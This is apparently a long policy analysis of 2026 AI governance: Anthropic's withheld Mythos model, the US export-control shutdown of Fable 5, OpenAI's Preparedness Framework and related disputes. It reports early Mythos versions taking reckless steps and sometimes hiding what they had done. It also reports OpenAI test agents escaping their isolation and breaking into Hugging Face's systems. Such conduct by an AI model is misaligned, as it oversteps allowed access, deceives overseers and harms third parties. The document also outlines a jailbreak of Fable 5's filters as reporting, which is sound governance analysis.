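Everyone in the Pentagon dispute recognised that the stakes were high, unlike the people who approved ChatGPT's flattering update, who thought they were making a routine product improvement. Amodei feared that an unreliable machine would kill the wrong people, or that a democracy would use AI to watch its own citizens. Hegseth feared that a company would gain "veto power" over military operations and that American troops would die as a result. Each had heard the other's case in person and thought the danger he feared was more serious.

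Better information could have narrowed this disagreement but not ended it. Tests could measure how often Claude misidentifies a target, but they could not settle who should decide when a general and a supplier disagree. Whether the supposed back door existed, however, was a question of fact, and the Pentagon's own evaluators, who test each new Claude model before the military uses it, were well placed to investigate it.

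Officials seem not to have looked very hard for less drastic measures. Hegseth saw the designation as a grave decision, but he announced it on 27 February, before anyone had written down the case for it. Michael's four-page memo, which contains the government's entire rationale, is dated 2 March and does not discuss less drastic measures. The government later conceded procedural errors.

The practical stakes in February may have been smaller than either man made them sound. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any, and Amodei knew of no case in which the two exceptions had held up the military's use of Claude. If both were right, the two sides were fighting mainly over precedent, which would help explain why Michael believed on 4 March that a deal was close.

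The dispute led more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about their association with it, and the company told the court that the full measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* noted that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April officials began discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started to deploy it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. On 17 April Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials, two months before the government forced Anthropic's newest models offline.

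## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public, April 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a much stronger model on 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum over military use of Claude. On 7 April, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public, largely because of its skill at breaking into software.

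### What the tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, describes a "striking leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that software makers do not yet know about. With very little human help, Mythos Preview found such flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to use them. Its ability to exploit flaws was more worrying than its ability to find them. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find flaws in the Firefox browser, but had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a test based on the same flaws, though with some of the browser's defences removed.

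Mythos Preview also solved all 35 challenges in one of Anthropic's older tests on every attempt, so that test could no longer measure improvement. In a simulation run by outside testers, it completed an attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done this, but the network had no active defenders. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a well-configured, up-to-date sandbox. The evidence of danger was therefore stronger for a small company with weak security than for a well-guarded power station.

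Anthropic had also tested the model on real software. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security.

### A decision the safety policy did not require

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not from cyberattacks, and judged the risk of catastrophe low.

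The Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on how the new model changed the company's risk assessment. Anthropic says only that "we" decided to withhold the model. Amodei, who shares final authority over deployment, could presumably have overruled the decision.

Some readers took the footnote as proof that the policy had failed, because it would have allowed the release of a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell. Others thought the policy set a minimum and managers had gone beyond it. Either way, the public's protection depended on the judgement of a few executives, who could have changed their minds without breaking any of the company's own rules.

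Anthropic was quicker to let its own staff use the model. It first held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Early versions nevertheless took some reckless steps to finish difficult tasks and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. The company also admitted that, late in its evaluations, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

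### From 12 partners to about 200

Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block suspicious requests, because a defender looking for a flaw asks much the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

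On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it merged the project into a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

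Staged access is meant to let defenders use a powerful model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have a model as good. A flaw stops being useful to attackers once the software's owner has repaired it and users have installed the repair. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months of June.

### Whether defenders used their head start

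Staged access works only if defenders find mostly the same flaws that attackers would find later and can repair them in time. The model and the list of unrepaired flaws must also stay secret. Publishing a repair also carries some risk, because attackers can study it and attack machines whose owners have not installed it.

Flaws proved easy to find with Mythos Preview. In its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

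Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which much of the internet relies on and volunteers often maintain. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
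|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic misses some repairs and some of the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check will be false alarms. Beyond this backlog, most of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged by November were still waiting for a person to look at them.

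Maintainers also rated many of the flaws as less serious than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the two sets of ratings about five months after the launch. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202.

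Other developers caught up, one of them within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

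OpenAI can still monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and cut off their access, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put such models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It called the gap "preparation time" for defenders.

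That month Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still looked weak, scoring 32.2 per cent in a British and American assessment in which the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, the leading closed model in June, on three new simulated networks. So about seven months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, anyone could probably download a model about as good at attacking networks.

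Seven months was long enough for a company like Mozilla, which controls its own code and employs people to fix it, but not for the volunteers. A better tool for finding flaws did little to relieve their shortage of time. Anthropic had recognised by May that fixing flaws was the bottleneck, and partners increasingly used the model to write patches as well.

### Marketing, private power and foreigners

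Calling a product too dangerous to release is good advertising, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also planned to charge Glasswing members for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compares the case with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 out of general caution and that turned out to be harmless. He argues that Mythos Preview posed a specific danger, because giving it to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software.

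AISI and Mozilla confirmed the model's ability, so the warning had a basis. The prediction of immediate chaos looks less accurate. In late August, four months after GPT-5.5 went on sale, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, still described the flood of AI-enabled attacks as something to come and warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI's controls may have held attackers back, or attackers may be slow to adopt new tools. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. OpenAI was heading for a share offering too, so its choice doesn't settle whether caution or marketing was the motive.

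A more lasting objection is that a private company decided whose software would be safer. JPMorganChase could search its systems with a tool that other banks lacked, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic could reply that somebody had to choose quickly, and that repairing widely shared software such as Linux also protects people outside the project. That is a good reason to include the Linux Foundation but a weaker one to include a bank. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this work, but in October the company was still deciding who could join.

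Foreign governments and firms had particular reason to complain, since all the named launch partners were American. Anthropic also presented the model's abilities as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The British government's institute did test the model, and the June expansion partly met the complaint. Foreigners also benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixes its products, but Apple will not check the software that runs another country's tax office or hospitals. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, so a list of 200 left out nearly all of them, including those in America.

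General release would have given the model to all software owners at once, along with every criminal who could pay. The case for staged access is strongest when few people can repair a flaw that affects many, as with an operating system. It is weaker for software that only one town or company runs, because its owners are the only people likely to look for flaws and are the last to get the model.

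### What officials learned before June

By 7 April Anthropic was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a month earlier. Officials now learned from the company that its model could find ways into the software the government uses.

Officials' behaviour changed within weeks. In April, Amodei held talks at the White House and the National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos. The government then worked with Anthropic for several weeks before the June expansion of Project Glasswing. Anthropic presented the expansion as its own decision, and there is no public sign that officials could veto its choice of who received the model or its decision to withhold it. Officials had learned that a commercial model could be a matter of national security before its release, but they still depended on its developer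 to tell them. Later in June they went beyond advising and forced Fable 5 offline.

### The same approach to cryptography

Anthropic again had to decide what to withhold when its models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two new attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use. But on 5 December Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

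The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought their switch to those standards forward by years, to the first half of 2027, and urged everyone else to switch quickly.

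Secrecy made the message hard to judge. On 2 December the National Security Agency, speaking alone, had called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the government coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Johnson took the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

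The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. This is the same complaint made about Project Glasswing, except that even fewer people have access to the knowledge. The secrecy is more excusable here. A programmer has to know where a flaw is to repair it, but a bank can replace its cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the old version, and the replacement already exists. However, the bank can't work out which of its systems to replace first until somebody names the algorithm.

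## The US government forces Anthropic's newest models offline, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after releasing them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described the order as the government's first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

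Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing.

### A voluntary scheme and a quarrel over access

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. Developers could let the government test a model up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. Trump had put off an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order he signed expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, which Just Security noted he could not lawfully have created anyway without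 a statute to base it on. Ten days after the signing, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the export-control statute.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened export controls over this. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had cut off access without any such threat. On either account, officials had more say over Project Glasswing than Anthropic's announcements suggested. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

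Nobody in government stopped the launch on 9 June. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic also says it had explicit approval, though one source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told officials the date several times and heard no objection. At the launch, Anthropic said that probably nobody could make a model immune to jailbreaks, so officials had reason to expect that somebody would find a jailbreak. Officials had also told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

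### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. That week Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to look for software flaws when its filters should have stopped it, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan, who cite sources familiar with Amazon. The Irish Times reports that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday, and Nolan cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

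According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon shared its report with officials on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then called a meeting of top White House officials.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration talked to the company for hours, starting early that day, but could not persuade it to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the start of the 90 minutes at the arrival of the formal letter, at about 5:20. If the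 Anthropic source is right, the first deadline passed at 2:30 and the letter arrived a little over four hours after the first call. Accounts also differ on whether Amodei was available. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch within 15 minutes.

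The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic refused to do. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who described Anthropic's first response as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". People close to the company deny that it ever refused to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Security experts told The Irish Times that a fix would take weeks, so Anthropic could only have withdrawn the model that afternoon, and Amodei clearly argued against doing so. Bessent reportedly told him on one call that he was making a bad decision.

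At Trump's direction, Lutnick phoned Amodei to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Amodei called back that night after realising he would have to take the models offline altogether, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick had formal authority over export controls, but he was acting for Trump. Bessent also had a large part in the decision, although his department doesn't oversee AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) explains that companies trusted Bessent, who had worried since the spring about what Mythos could do to banks. It also describes a feud between Bessent and Cairncross, and says the administration was losing its technical advisers.

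It is still unclear whether any technical agency examined the jailbreak before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also said the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem was apparent, but Axios does not say whether it did so before 5:21 on Friday. Less than a day passed between Amazon's report and the letter, so any tests must have been quick, and they would have had to overturn an approval the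 same department had given days before.

Officials gave three different reasons for the shutdown, and each implied a different condition for ending it. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, the only one of the three concerns that a better filter would have addressed. Another official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this suspicion with it.

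### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. For example, letting an Indian engineer on a work visa read controlled designs in San Francisco counts as exporting them to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the rule.

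Lutnick imposed the rule through an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. This one covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and breaches could bring criminal penalties.

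Switching the models off for everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to comply that night. Checking users' passports would not have been enough, because many people use Claude through another company's software, which passes their requests on automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned business customers that a foreign employee could reach the models through a sales platform or a coding tool without logging in to Claude.

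Using a model over the internet may not be an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What Commerce might control | Whom this would reach | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign staff, since users never receive the weights | Well: the weights are the technology itself |
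| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | Arguably: an answer may be information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly: remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export |

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, targeted the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014 and still on the department's website, in which the department told companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

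The government could reply that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can copy much of the model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the finished programs that computers run, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

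Both legal grounds in the government's letter have problems. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence users from countries including China and Russia, and it is hard to see how it covers a Canadian office worker. The second is a power to put interim controls on emerging technology, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had met those requirements, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published on 18 June. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the government's letter was public, thought the government had at least a plausible case. After the text was published, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

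Anthropic obeyed the order and did not sue, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left a court with little reason to decide whether he had the power to impose them.

### What the jailbreak showed

Sacks said the jailbreak gave users "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it had found only a few minor ones that were already known.

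Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

Independent experts mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than a hundred security specialists signed an open letter, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asking the government to lift the controls. They described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders,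 experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The administration called an expert whom Anthropic had enlisted a "radical Democrat", but the expert's politics have no bearing on whether Haiku can write the same code.

But these comparisons show only that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was harmless, not what the same technique would have produced on a harder target. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, which is hard to reconcile with "not uniquely good". If Amazon's method had given the public those abilities, officials would have been right to act fast. Fox Business reported that the method had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic said that none of its testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. One could settle this by using Amazon's technique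 on Fable 5 with a difficult new target and comparing the result with what Mythos 5 does without the filters. If the government ran such a test before 12 June, it has not published the result.

An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos. That answers the complaint that the government had left GPT-5.5 online with the same weakness. But if weaker models were not a threat, the evidence from Amazon, which several of them could reproduce, did not show the danger officials had in mind. Officials were acting on a suspicion about what else the technique might do. A short suspension to check that suspicion would have been defensible, particularly since Anthropic had spent two months warning how dangerous an unfiltered model would be.

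Forcing Mythos 5 offline is harder to justify. A way round Fable 5's filters gave nothing new to Mythos 5's users, because Anthropic had already chosen them to work with fewer safeguards. Shutting them out makes sense if officials suspected that one of them had given China access. Otherwise it took a tool away from people who were repairing important software.

Some of those people worked for America's allies. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had directed national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* remarks that the government then made Anthropic do exactly this to friendly governments. Al Carns, a British MP, said UK hospitals had been using Fable 5. French politicians who wanted their country to have its own AI now had a good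 example to support their case. Lutnick had told Amodei he wanted the models offline, so he foresaw the immediate effect. There is much less evidence that anyone had considered the allies before 5:21 p.m.

### What it took to get the models back

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior engineers were in Washington. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could get round, which no AI company can provide. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. CAISI and the National Security Agency then judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

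Mythos 5 came back first, for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees from the controls, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a newly trained classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier is a smaller AI system that checks conversations for dangerous requests. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The filter now also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's paraphrase is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the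 safeguards that the shutdown was supposed to correct.

In the end, officials settled for a filter against one known technique. Anthropic also promised them earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

Anthropic, Amazon and others began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the current proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it

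- takes the user further beyond what other tools can do;
- works for many kinds of attack;
- needs little effort to turn into a real attack;
- is easy to find out about.

Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score near the bottom on the first of these, though it seems to have taken little skill to use. With such a scale, officials and the company could at least have argued about the same thing on Friday, though they still would not have known how far to trust each other's tests.

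### The White House becomes the gatekeeper

OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request. On 26 June, the day Lutnick let some customers back into Mythos 5, it launched its GPT-5.6 series only as a preview for a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the models to everyone. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

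Reports differ on who picked the partners. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government. RANE says the federal government had vetted them, and PYMNTS says the administration had approved them. This matters because whoever approves such a list, as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing, gives some companies an advantage over their competitors.

No law gives the White House this power, and the June order disclaims it. But after 12 June a developer had to consider what might happen if it declined to volunteer. Asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

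Critics on both left and right said this amounted to licensing. From the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary order had become an involuntary system of preapproval. From the left, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepted that a different president might legitimately have acted against Mythos, but objected that nothing now stops an administration from favouring its friends. Its hypothetical example is the Republican National Committee becoming a "trusted partner" before an election while its Democratic counterpart does not. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to know because the list and the criteria are secret.

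The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who is allowed to read it, or whether it prevents a company from sharing a model with a foreign government. Keeping some tests secret may be justified, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of covered models or the deadlines for a decision.

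Anthropic is in an awkward position to complain, because two days before the letter Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that independent testers find unacceptably dangerous. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The company repeated both points on the night of the shutdown. The government can now block models in practice, but Congress has not passed the safeguards he asked for.

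### Beijing's written rules

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI came into force. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launching it to the Chinese public. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

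Unlike the American framework, China's technical standard is public. The version issued in February 2024 required companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Developers therefore know what to aim for, though local officials also run their own tests and can delay a product without giving a public reason.

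The standard deals mostly with speech rather than the kind of hacking ability that alarmed Washington. The first risk it lists is content that incites people to subvert state power. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. Beijing has a separate list of technologies that companies need permission to export. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave it a say over any sale of the app. It could use the same power over a model's weights.

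It did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nearly equals Mythos 5 at attacking networks. Lutnick was able to have Mythos 5 switched off in an evening because an American company controlled the servers it ran on, but neither government can do that to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

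## OpenAI slows one model and shelves another, August to November 2026

Eight weeks after the US government forced Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI held back one of its own without being ordered to. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the highest danger level for hacking. It released Astra with restrictions four weeks later, cancelled a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

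### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Those thresholds are far higher than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in the company's legal framework. A decision on a new model goes through five steps.

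1. Staff test the model for these abilities, during development as well as before release. If the model may be underperforming on purpose, they use methods that overcome this or assume a cautious upper bound.
2. They compare the results with two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases a known risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.
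3. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards the model needs.
4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can halt a release.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, its rule is to "halt further development".

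Leadership can overrule the advisers, who cannot block anything by themselves, and the board committee can overrule leadership to stop a release. Saunders objected to much the same arrangement in 2023. He was uncomfortable that the chief executive was still the main decision-maker, that the advisory group could be overridden, and that outsiders' role was unclear. He also pointed out that OpenAI could fire a dissenting adviser and then threaten to take away their valuable shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since retreated from the agreements that allowed this threat, and the committee gained its explicit power to halt a release after his complaint, but the chief executive's role in the procedure has hardly changed.

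Like the commitment that Saunders and his colleagues won in 2023, the current framework makes an exception for dangerous models whose risk OpenAI has reduced. Leadership may approve a Critical model once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that drew criticism when Fortune (2025) reported on it. The clause lets the least careful company lower everyone's standards, although withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if users can buy it from another company. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts about Astra.

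### The incident at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

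OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computers, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI already monitored its internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work, but it later conceded that this monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. In terms of situation awareness, the company had projected that danger would come from one kind of work and had watched other work less closely.

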